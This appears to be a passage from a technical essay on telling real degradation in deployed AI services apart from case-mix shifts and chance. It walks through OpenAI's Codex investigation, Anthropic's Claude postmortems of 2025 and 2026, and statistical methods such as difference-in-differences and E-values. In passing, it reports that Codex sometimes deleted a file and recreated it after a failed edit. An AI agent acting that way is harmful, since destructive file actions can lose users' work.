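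Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. NinjaHawk estimates that accuracy fell by 1.5 points from the first window to the last, slightly more than the difference between the two averages, with a standard error of 1.8. The true change could plausibly be anything from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise. NinjaHawk also estimates that a ten-day window could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more.

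NinjaHawk also checked whether the test could detect deliberate changes. Lowering the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut accuracy by 8.3 points, with a margin of error of 4.5, and shortened its output by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which is within the 6.3-point margin of error. These trials used fewer answers than a ten-day window does, but a test that may not detect a different model can't rule out a subtler change by the provider.

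Choosing questions the model sometimes gets wrong can also bring in questions that are hard to grade, as evidently happened here. In a review of 80 questions, NinjaHawk found eight answer keys that looked incorrect and about 30 ambiguous questions. The test also leaves out every question the model always got right at launch, so it would miss a new fault that affects only those.

The reduced effort showed much more clearly in output length than in accuracy. Probing the model's output probabilities is another sensitive method. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of their hourly one-letter request at $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on multiple-choice questions. A change in output length or output probabilities is a reason to run a larger accuracy test.

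Daily scores are easy to misread without error margins. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives about 100 everyday tasks to 16 models, most of them daily, and reports two weeks of results from August 2026. It suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release, based on the daily ups and downs in their scores. But a model that passes 70% of 100 tasks can easily move by four or five points from one day to the next by chance. The scores of two DeepSeek models swung the most, but those models could take only the 35 or so tasks without images, and chance would also produce the largest swings in the scores based on the fewest tasks.

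A similar problem affects *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). Tschisgale and Wulff gave the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend. They attribute about 20% of the variation between time points to daily and weekly rhythms, and suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy.

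The published results give little support for a rhythm. Single answers varied so much that averages of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 by chance alone. The actual figure, worked back from the published results, was about 0.083, so a rhythm would explain almost none of the variation. The analysis also tested nearly 90 possible rhythms, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would be expected to pass by chance. Six passed, none with a period of exactly 24 hours. A weekend effect in GPT-4o could still exist, but finding it would take many more answers at each time and more than one question.

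## Codex in 2025: changing use and small faults together

In daily use, unlike in a fixed test, people change how they work while engineers change the system, and a decline can come from both at once. This seems to have happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses a language model to edit a programmer's files and run commands. Around the launch of GPT-5-Codex, a new model for the agent, on 15 September 2025, a growing number of users complained publicly that Codex had become worse.

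Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, and his team describe OpenAI's investigation in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). At first, neither the main product metrics nor the team's own use of Codex showed a problem. By the end of October, the team had found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. They blamed a combination of changes in use and several smaller faults.

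### How OpenAI searched for a fault

The team first made complaints easier to trace. A new version of the client, the program installed on users' computers, let users mark a session as a bug, a good result or a bad result and add a comment. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Reports sent through the feedback command can't show whether quality is falling, because OpenAI publicised the command at launch, and that alone would bring in more complaints. They are better for comparing parts of the system. If one cluster of servers handles 10% of sessions but accounts for 20% of the bad results, that cluster is worth testing, although its users may just have harder tasks.

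OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, so they would run into the same faults. It removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn part of the software on or off for some users or requests. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test. But each removal changed the service, so if complaints had stopped, nobody could have told which flag had caused them.

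Finally, the engineers ran evaluations on the live system, covering every client version from 0.40 onwards and each type of hardware.

### Faults in the system

Some of the older hardware did slightly worse in these evaluations, and OpenAI stopped using it. Tibo doesn't say how large the difference was or what share of traffic this hardware handled, so it's unknown how much it contributed to the complaints.

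Another bug was in constrained sampling, which limits the words a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug led the model into sequences of text unlike those it had learned from, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an answer about a programming project changes from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if it had made all of them fail, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than 0.25 percentage points, so a company's main metrics might not show a fault like this even when it is obvious to the people it affects.

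The team also found problems in the model's behavior. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again, which could lose the user's work if something interrupted the process. It also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits. Tibo gives no evidence that either behavior had become more common, so they are weaknesses but not necessarily degradation.

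Engineers also ruled out several other possible causes. Neither web search nor two months of changes to the model's standing instructions had made results worse. The engineers reviewed over 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model and compared the exact input it produced in different months. They found two extra newline characters around the list of tools and concluded that these made no difference.

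OpenAI did not publish how small a change its evaluations could detect, which makes these results less convincing. The daily test of Claude Opus 5.5 could have missed a drop of several points. OpenAI's evaluations may have been much larger, but without the number of tasks or the margins of error, "no effect" could still include a change of a few points.

### More tools and more summaries

Meanwhile, more people were using Codex, and using it more often. Turns and tokens (pieces of text) per session had stayed fairly steady, but users were attaching more external tools, such as connections to databases or issue trackers. Each tool adds a description to the model's input and gives the model one more option. Citing evaluations, Tibo recommends simple setups but doesn't say how much an extra tool reduces accuracy. An operator who tracked only session length would have missed this change in case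 mix.

Compaction was also becoming more common in sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nearly fills the window, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. After several compactions, the model could be working from a summary of earlier summaries. OpenAI changed the software to avoid this and added a warning advising users to start new conversations.

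Compaction became more common while tokens per session held steady, which is odd. Tool descriptions may have filled more of the window, or users may have started to compact conversations by hand. The average can also stay steady while a minority of very long sessions grows. Tibo doesn't say which explanation is right, but does mention that compaction encouraged some of the changes in behaviour. Someone who would once have started a new conversation could now stay in the old one, so OpenAI had helped to create the harder case mix.

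### Interaction between use and weakness

Compaction is hard to classify as either case mix or degradation. In an invented example, 5% of sessions without compaction and 20% of sessions with it fail in both September and October. The share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, so the overall failure rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%.

The 3-point rise equals the 20-point increase in the share of compacted sessions multiplied by the 15-point difference in failure rate between compacted and other sessions. Compaction raises the overall failure rate only if it is both used and harmful, so its use and its harm interact.

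The formula from the readmission model assigns all 3 points to covariate shift, since only the shares changed between the months. This correctly describes what changed, because Codex does no worse in October on either kind of session. It suggests that users should go back to shorter conversations, as OpenAI advises in its warning. But an engineer could instead compare Codex with a version whose compaction does no harm. By that standard, the weakness accounts for a loss of 1.5 points in September and 4.5 in October, so the whole 3-point increase comes from the system and the remedy is to fix compaction. The two calculations use the same data but different standards of comparison.

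If compaction itself also gets worse, dividing the increase in failures between changing use and worse performance requires a convention too. For example, if the failure rate of compacted sessions rises from 20% to 24%, the overall rate in October is 10.7%, an increase of 4.2 points. As with the weekend requests in the opening example, the amount attributed to each change depends on which is calculated first.

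| Convention | Points due to mix | Points due to performance | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 3.0 | 1.2 | Restoring September's software would save 1.2 points in October |
| Change the performance first | 3.8 | 0.4 | Restoring September's pattern of use would save 3.8 points in October |
| Average the two | 3.4 | 0.8 | A fair summary, but it doesn't match any available repair |

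The two savings can't be added together, because either repair would remove the same 0.8 points. Their sum is 5.0 points, more than the whole increase. The second convention also shows how a fixed test can mislead. A test with September's mix would show a decline of only 0.4 points, so the engineer might keep the new software, although restoring the old version would save three times as much on October's sessions.

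None of these figures measures how much a better compaction method would help. Halving the failure rate of compacted sessions from 24% to 12% would lower the overall failure rate by 3.6 points, three times as much as restoring the old version would. Estimating how each possible repair would affect current sessions is more useful for deciding what to do than arguing about how to divide up the past increase.

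In a real log, splitting by compaction risks the same over-adjustment as splitting by conversation length, because worse early answers can lead to more compaction. Long sessions may also involve harder tasks, so they might fail more often even with perfect summaries. OpenAI's evaluations could separate the effect of compaction from that of task difficulty if they ran the same task with different numbers of compactions, but Tibo doesn't describe their design. Compaction also isn't always harmful compared with the alternatives. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test made of puzzle games tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. The gain came from the two settings together, but it suggests that well-built compaction can help a model through a long task.

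### User retention as an outcome measure

For most coding sessions, OpenAI doesn't know whether the result was any good, so the team trained models to predict hourly user retention from the language model, client version, operating system, time of day, serving cluster, hardware and the user's plan. Tibo doesn't define hourly retention, but it presumably measures whether people who are active in one hour come back in a later one. If users on one type of hardware leave more often than users who match them on the other factors, that hardware may be giving worse answers.

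The reliability of such a comparison depends on the feature. If the system assigns sessions to machines regardless of user or task, comparing machines is almost as good as a randomised experiment. But people choose their plans and decide when to update the client, so users of the newest version may be the most enthusiastic ones. Comparing times of day is even less reliable, because people stop work in the evening however good the answers are. Time of day also distorts hardware comparisons if the older machines are used mainly at busy times.

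Retention can also rise when Codex gets worse. A programmer who has finished a task may close Codex, while one who got a bad answer may stay to try again. And if the most dissatisfied users leave for good, retention may later rise because the remaining users are more satisfied.

Codex subscriptions have had five-hour and weekly usage limits, so a satisfied heavy user can disappear from the log for hours. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, counted six resets of the weekly Codex limit within two weeks in July 2026. Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI had been undercounting the usage of some requests, and that users reached their limits sooner after it corrected this. The resets and the correction could both alter retention even if the quality of answers stayed the same.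 This is a serious problem when comparing weeks, but much less so when comparing machines in the same hour.

For the older hardware, the retention data and the evaluations agreed. Together they are better evidence than either alone, because the evaluations kept the tasks the same and the retention data came from real work. But Tibo reports only "some support" from the retention analysis and gives no effect size, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

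### A fault the investigation missed

OpenAI was investigating itself, and it had an interest in finding nothing serious. To its credit, it disclosed several faults that users could not have confirmed on their own, but an outside developer later found another the team had missed.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced the fault to a security measure that first reached users on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0 of the client. Before the main program started, the client deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. On some computers, programs that Codex ran then used, without any error message, slow mathematical libraries or the ordinary processor instead of the graphics chip. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. He reports that some work on graphics chips became 100 to 300 times slower.

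The fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings, and OpenAI did not fix it until January 2026, after Fitch reported the cause. Fitch's page partly advertises his own skills, and his harsh remarks about OpenAI's team deserve some caution, but OpenAI's release notes thank him for the investigation.

OpenAI's evaluations had covered client versions from before and after this change. They could still have missed the fault, because it appeared only on the minority of computers that kept their libraries in certain places. This is another interaction, since the fault required both the new version and one of those library locations. A retention model with client version and operating system among its features would probably miss it too, unless many users were affected.

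The fault can't explain the first complaints, which came before 1 October, and Fitch doesn't estimate how many people it affected. It slowed the tools but didn't make the model's answers themselves worse. But it shows that good engineers with access to the whole system can finish searching for faults while a severe one still affects some users.

### Later incidents in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published another investigation this detailed in 2026, although it has acknowledged further problems. On 15 May it responded to reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, it announced the next day that it had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of degradation in Codex. It didn't identify the issues or publish a formal report. The timeline from OpenAI's status page, reproduced in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation*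 (2026), shows that OpenAI applied a remedy within about eight and a half hours of opening the incident. OpenAI also promised to reset usage limits that evening, so any rise in use afterwards would be poor evidence that the repair had worked.

In August, ChatGPT users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, that a smaller model was answering them although they had selected GPT-5.6. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, said that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, but gave no details of how it checks that activity. If such limits caused the complaints, an evaluation run from an unrestricted account would not have detected the problem. The operator would need to record which model answered each request and compare users with and without limited access.

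On 27 October OpenAI opened another incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), this time for developers who use the model through its API. The first notice listed three affected services but gave no cause.

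## Claude in 2025 and 2026: real faults that looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic has twice investigated complaints about Claude that resembled those about Codex. Both times it found faults that its own tests had missed, and it published the dates when each began and ended. An analyst with the logs can check whether the failure rate changed on those dates.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

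Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Nvidia and Google chips. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own products and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. The bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Friday 29 August, a routine change to load balancing caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on Sunday 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach Bedrock, the last platform, until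 18 September. Anyone who compared that Sunday with the weekdays before it might have mistaken the fault for a weekend effect, although the cause was a change made on a Friday.

A configuration error on servers with Google chips caused the second bug, which began on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

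The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the Google chips. Claude's software chooses each token from the most probable candidates, which it found using a fast approximate method. With some batch sizes and model settings, this method returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 until 4 September and probably Opus 3 until 12 September. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

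Engineers could easily have missed the compiler bug if they replayed a prompt only once. The same prompt might work on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Replaying a request also doesn't reproduce the other requests in its batch. To find a fault like this, an operator has to replay requests many times on the live servers.

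Because batch size depends on traffic, such a bug could also come and go with the time of day. To users, that would look like the company saving money at busy times. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the compiler bug followed a daily pattern.

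### How sticky routing concentrated the harm

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up requests too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 requests, and 400 of the 50,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If the system chose a server independently for each request, about 330 people would have at least one request misrouted, and hardly any would have more than two. If routing were completely sticky, eight people would have all 50 requests misrouted and the other 992 would have none.

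The share of misrouted requests is the same in both cases. In the first, a third of the users occasionally get an odd answer, which they may put down to bad luck. In the second, eight people find the product broken, and everyone else tells them it works fine. Anthropic received contradictory reports of this kind.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the incident had at least one message misrouted. This figure is higher than the 16% because it counts people over several weeks, and someone who sends hundreds of messages has many chances to reach a wrong server. Anthropic did not publish how the misrouted messages were distributed among these users. It also did not say how much worse the answers were, so the 16% measures only exposure to the fault, and the share of requests that failed because of it is unknown.

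Sticky routing also makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Fifty misrouted requests from one conversation are closer to one observation than to fifty, because they share a user, a task and a server. An analyst who treats them as independent will calculate margins of error that are too narrow.

### How an average hides a severe fault

A fault that affects only part of the traffic raises the overall failure rate by a simple product:

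rise in overall failure rate = share of requests affected × extra failure rate among them

Suppose 5% of correctly routed requests fail, and misrouting raises the failure rate to 25%. These rates are invented, but the shares are those Anthropic reported.

| Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | |
| 0.8% (from 5 August) | 5.16% | 0.16 |
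| 16% (worst hour) | 8.20% | 3.20 |

The affected requests fail five times as often as the others, yet for more than three weeks the average failure rate would have risen by only 0.16 percentage points. Even if every misrouted request had failed, it would have risen by 0.76 points. A shift in case mix that moves just 1.6% of traffic from simple to hard requests also adds 0.16 points, at the opening example's weekday failure rates of 2% for simple requests and 12% for hard ones.

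An operator would need to grade about 295,000 requests from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.16 points at the usual significance level. Comparing misrouted requests with correctly routed ones would take only about 50 of each, preferably from separate conversations. But the log would need to record which server answered each request, and someone would have to think of comparing servers. An operator who doesn't know where to look may have to try hundreds of slices of traffic, and some healthy slices will look faulty by chance.

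### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second incident began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
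| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate one, in which Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic later called the decision the wrong tradeoff. For people who left the setting alone, this was degradation, even though the model hadn't changed.

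The second change was meant to save computation by clearing Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because its servers had to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached.

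The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

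Anthropic hasn't said how many evaluations it ran, how large this one was, or whether 3% means percentage points. If a model passes about 70% of 500 tasks, two separate runs typically differ by about three percentage points through chance alone. The worst result among many evaluations will also tend to overstate the harm. But two models showed a similar drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and restoring the old prompt had little downside. It was therefore sensible to act on the result even though it might not have been statistically significant.

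### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

In both incidents, Anthropic could not at first distinguish early reports of the faults from the usual variation in feedback. The faults also affected different users at different times. In late March 2026, someone who used Claude Code in short bursts was affected only by the lower effort setting, while someone who came back to a session after lunch was also affected by the reasoning bug. Anthropic wrote that "the aggregate effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation".

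Anthropic's own tests in 2025 "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the task can still end well. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic, because it had no good way to match reports to recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback.

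Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. Six months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), staff were using different builds of Claude Code from customers. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and automatic tests don't usually leave sessions idle that long. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Even once they were looking for it, they needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

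Users who analysed their own logs had a different problem, because the stored record of Claude's reasoning had changed. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude came to reason less and do less research before editing files. InfoQ considers this a close match for the three causes that Anthropic later blamed. Another log analysis put the fall in reasoning at about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that Claude Code had begun to hide the reasoning from users, so their local transcripts no longer contained it, though Claude still produced it. He added that since 9 February Opus 4.6 had been setting the length of its own thinking. The lower default effort came too late to explain a fall in February. The 67% figure therefore mixes a change in the records with a possible real change in behaviour,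 and neither is among Anthropic's three causes.

### Comparing affected and unaffected traffic

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. A before-and-after figure like this includes any change in the work that people gave Claude. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing such changes, as long as they also occur in a group that the fault didn't reach:

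effect = (change in affected traffic) − (change in unaffected traffic)

For the 2026 incident, the natural comparison is between Claude Code and the direct API, because developers who called Opus 4.6 through the API got the same model without any of the three changes. The illustrative analysis below uses invented failure rates and assumes that someone has graded a random sample of Opus 4.6 tasks from both products by the same standard. Anthropic has not published an analysis like it.

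| Period in 2026 | Changes in force | Claude Code failures | API failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February–2 March | None | 10.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| 5–25 March | Lower effort | 12.5% | 9.0% | 3.5 |
| 27 March–6 April | Lower effort and lost reasoning | 14.0% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 8–9 April | Lost reasoning | 12.5% | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| 11–15 April | None | 11.5% | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 17–19 April | Length limit | 12.0% | 9.5% | 2.5 |

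The periods leave out the days when Anthropic made a change, because those days contain sessions from before and after it. The dates can also be off by a day, as with the lower effort setting, which Cherny dates to 3 March and Anthropic's later post dates to 4 March.

After the first change, failures in Claude Code rise by 2.5 points. They also rise by 1.0 point on the API, perhaps because people everywhere are attempting harder tasks, so the method attributes the remaining 1.5 points to the lower effort. When the reasoning bug appears, the gap between Claude Code and the API grows by another point.

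Each rollback is a second test, because the gap should shrink by about as much as it grew. Here it falls by 1.5 points after 7 April and by 1.0 after 10 April, returning to 2.0. A gradual change in who uses Claude Code could widen the gap in March, but it would be unlikely to reverse on those two dates. Claude Code's own failure rate is still 1.5 points higher in mid-April than in February because the rise it shares with the API has remained, so its users could reasonably think the repairs had failed.

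Rollback dates are imperfect evidence, though. Anthropic restored the higher effort because of complaints, and people complain most when results are worst. If an unlucky week contributed to the decision, the next week would probably have looked better even without the rollback.

Other changes arrived on the same days. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists ten versions of Claude Code between 10 and 18 April. The version that fixed the reasoning bug also fixed a fault that made large sessions lose part of the conversation when users resumed them. Users would probably have described both problems as forgetfulness. The length limit came with a new model, Opus 4.7, and more than thirty other changes. With releases this frequent, almost any jump in complaints will follow one by a day or two, so an analyst should choose the dates to test before looking at the complaints.

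The three full days of the length limit were a Friday, a Saturday and a Sunday. If people do different work at weekends, the Claude Code figure changes for that reason too. Comparing it with the API figure corrects for this only if API traffic changes in the same way at weekends, which is doubtful because many API requests come from automated programs that run all week. It would be safer to compare those three days with the same days of earlier weeks, in both products.

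### What the comparison assumes

Difference-in-differences assumes that without the faults, both products' failure rates would have moved by the same number of percentage points. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. The two rates can start at different levels. Assuming equal proportional changes instead would give a different estimate. In the table, API failures rise from 8% to 9% in March, an increase of one eighth. If Claude Code's failure rate would also have risen by one eighth without any fault, it would have reached 11.25%, and the effect of the lower effort would be 1.25 percentage points instead of 1.5.

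An analyst can check whether the gap was steady before the first change, but Opus 4.6 had been out for only about three weeks by then. A steady gap in February would also be weak evidence about March, when the two groups of users may have become less alike.

Suppose established Claude Code users have a failure rate of 10%, and newcomers have a rate of 15% because they describe their tasks less clearly. If newcomers grow from 0% to 30% of sessions in March, the overall failure rate rises by 1.5 points. If the API has no such influx, the method attributes all 1.5 points to the lower effort setting, even if that setting did no harm.

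Something like this may well have happened. Nolan cites estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb that Claude's app had 20 million monthly users by the end of February and that user growth more than doubled in March. Anthropic limited use at peak hours, and some dissatisfied customers cancelled. In mid-March, according to *Claude's off-peak promotion is smart for servers, possibly bad for the grid*, Anthropic offered double usage for two weeks outside weekday peak hours, which would have moved some heavy users to evenings and weekends. If experienced programmers switched from Claude Code to calling the API directly, the mix would have changed in both groups.

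Following only accounts that used both products throughout would remove the newcomers, but also everyone who gave up in frustration, who may be the people the faults hurt most. Standardising both products to February's mix of tasks helps with recorded differences, but not with unrecorded ones such as how clearly people write their instructions.

The comparison group also has to be free of the faults. Claude Code sends its requests through Anthropic's API, and the 2026 changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. An analyst who counted all this traffic as "API" would put faulty sessions in both groups and underestimate the effect.

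For the reasoning bug, comparing sessions within Claude Code might work better. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, while an influx of new users would affect both idle and other sessions, though perhaps not equally. But the bug could also have changed which sessions went idle. If it made people reach their usage limits sooner, some would have had to stop and come back hours later, which would have put their sessions in the idle group.

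The 2025 routing bug allows another check because the share of misrouted requests rose about twentyfold. Fewer than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Vertex AI were misrouted, so that platform could serve as the comparison group. If misrouting caused the extra failures, the gap in failure rates between Anthropic's own API and Vertex AI should have grown roughly in proportion to the misrouted share. With the invented failure rates used earlier, the gap would grow from 0.16 percentage points to 3.2 in the worst hour. But the bug that produced stray characters was also affecting Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API that weekend, and not on Vertex AI, so the gap would reflect both bugs. Only 3 September falls between the end of that bug and the release of the routing fix, and the compiler bug may still have affected Sonnet 4 that day.

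A random rollout doesn't require the assumption of parallel trends, because the two groups differ only by chance. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, but it didn't say it would choose the first users at random. The lower effort default would have suited a random rollout, because Claude Code sends the effort level to the API as a setting. Anthropic could have given medium effort to a random half of its users in March and compared their results with the other half's.

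## A worked analysis of an AI system that fails more often at weekends

The invented service in the opening example fails on 4.0% of requests on weekdays and 6.7% at weekends. Real AI services also receive different requests at different times, so an operator who sees such a gap should expect case mix to explain some of it.

### How requests change with the day and hour

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot from January to September 2025. People asked about programming more often than games on weekdays, and about games more often at weekends. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night. The data exclude business accounts, whose use probably varies more over the week.

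In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. In Claude Code, backend architecture and data storage are among the tasks whose share falls most at weekends, while agent design, quantitative trading and games gain share.

Automated requests also vary by time of day and day of the week. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host publicly available models, found that requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. Its data suggest that batch jobs account for much of the weekday peaks. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that daily and weekly cycles persisted through a year in which the types of request also changed. Because the types of request can change over a year, an operator should compare weekends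 with weekdays from the same weeks.

None of this shows that weekend requests are harder. If personal requests failed 3% of the time and all others 8%, a rise in personal use from 35% to 50% would lower the overall failure rate from 6.25% to 5.5%. But Anthropic also found that the work people bring to Claude on nights and weekends leans towards better-paid occupations. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. A weekend request labelled "work" may therefore be harder than a weekday request with the same label.

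### Defining a failure and a weekend

In this analysis, a request fails if the answer is wrong or never arrives. Excluding timeouts would make whichever period had slower servers look more reliable than it was. The denominator is every request that reached the service, because requests that users rate or complete may not be typical. Suppose the operator grades a random sample of 100,000 requests from each period and finds the same failure rates as in the opening example.

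The operator also has to decide when the weekend starts, since Saturday begins in Tokyo while it is still Friday morning in California. This analysis tests whether the service gets worse, so it defines the weekend by the time at the operator's offices, which matters most for staffing and maintenance. It includes the user's local day as a feature of the request, because local time matters most for what people ask. A task that starts on Friday and ends on Saturday counts as a Friday request. If the operator sorted tasks by when they ended, a slower service would move some of Friday's longest tasks into the weekend.

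### Checking the grader

Many operators use another language model to grade answers. About 94% of weekend answers are good. If the grader wrongly failed an extra 0.75% of good answers at weekends, the recorded failure rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, the same amount that standardisation left unexplained.

The grader may cause part of the weekend gap. Someone may have updated it partway through the log, it may be a served model with weekend problems of its own, or staff may correct its mistakes only on weekdays. To check, the operator can take stored weekday and weekend answers, remove the dates, shuffle the answers and grade them all with one fixed version of the grader. If the gap shrinks, the original grading caused part of it. A fixed grader can still be harsher on the kinds of answer common at weekends, so people should also check a sample of its verdicts from each period.

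### What standardisation leaves

If the new grades match the old ones, standardisation attributes 2.0 points of the 2.7-point gap to the larger share of hard requests, leaving 0.7 points. With 100,000 requests from each period, the 95% range for this remainder is about 0.5 to 0.9 points.

That range is too narrow if many requests come from the same users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Even if the true standard error were two and a half times as large, the range would be about 0.1 to 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

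Next, the operator repeats the comparison for each serving path, because one faulty cluster of servers could account for nearly all of the excess weekend failures. Suppose the excess is about the same on every cluster, type of hardware and model version. The cause could still be something they share, such as a document index that engineers refresh every weekday morning but not at weekends. Or the weekend requests may be harder in a way that nobody recorded.

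### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

The weekend failure rate of 6.7% is 1.117 times the 6.0% expected from the mix of requests. The E-value measures how easily an unrecorded feature could explain such a ratio. It is the minimum strength that the feature's links with both the weekend and failure would need, after allowing for recorded features. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the formula, in which R is the observed ratio:

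E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Here the E-value is 1.117 + √(1.117 × 0.117), or 1.48. A hidden feature that was 1.48 times as common at weekends and made failure 1.48 times as likely could explain the whole remainder. If one of these ratios is lower, the other has to be higher. The formula comes from a bound that Ding and VanderWeele derived in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). A feature that is *a* times as common at weekends and makes failure *b* times as likely can produce a ratio of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). A feature that triples the risk of failure therefore needs to be only 1.19 times as common at weekends to explain the remainder.

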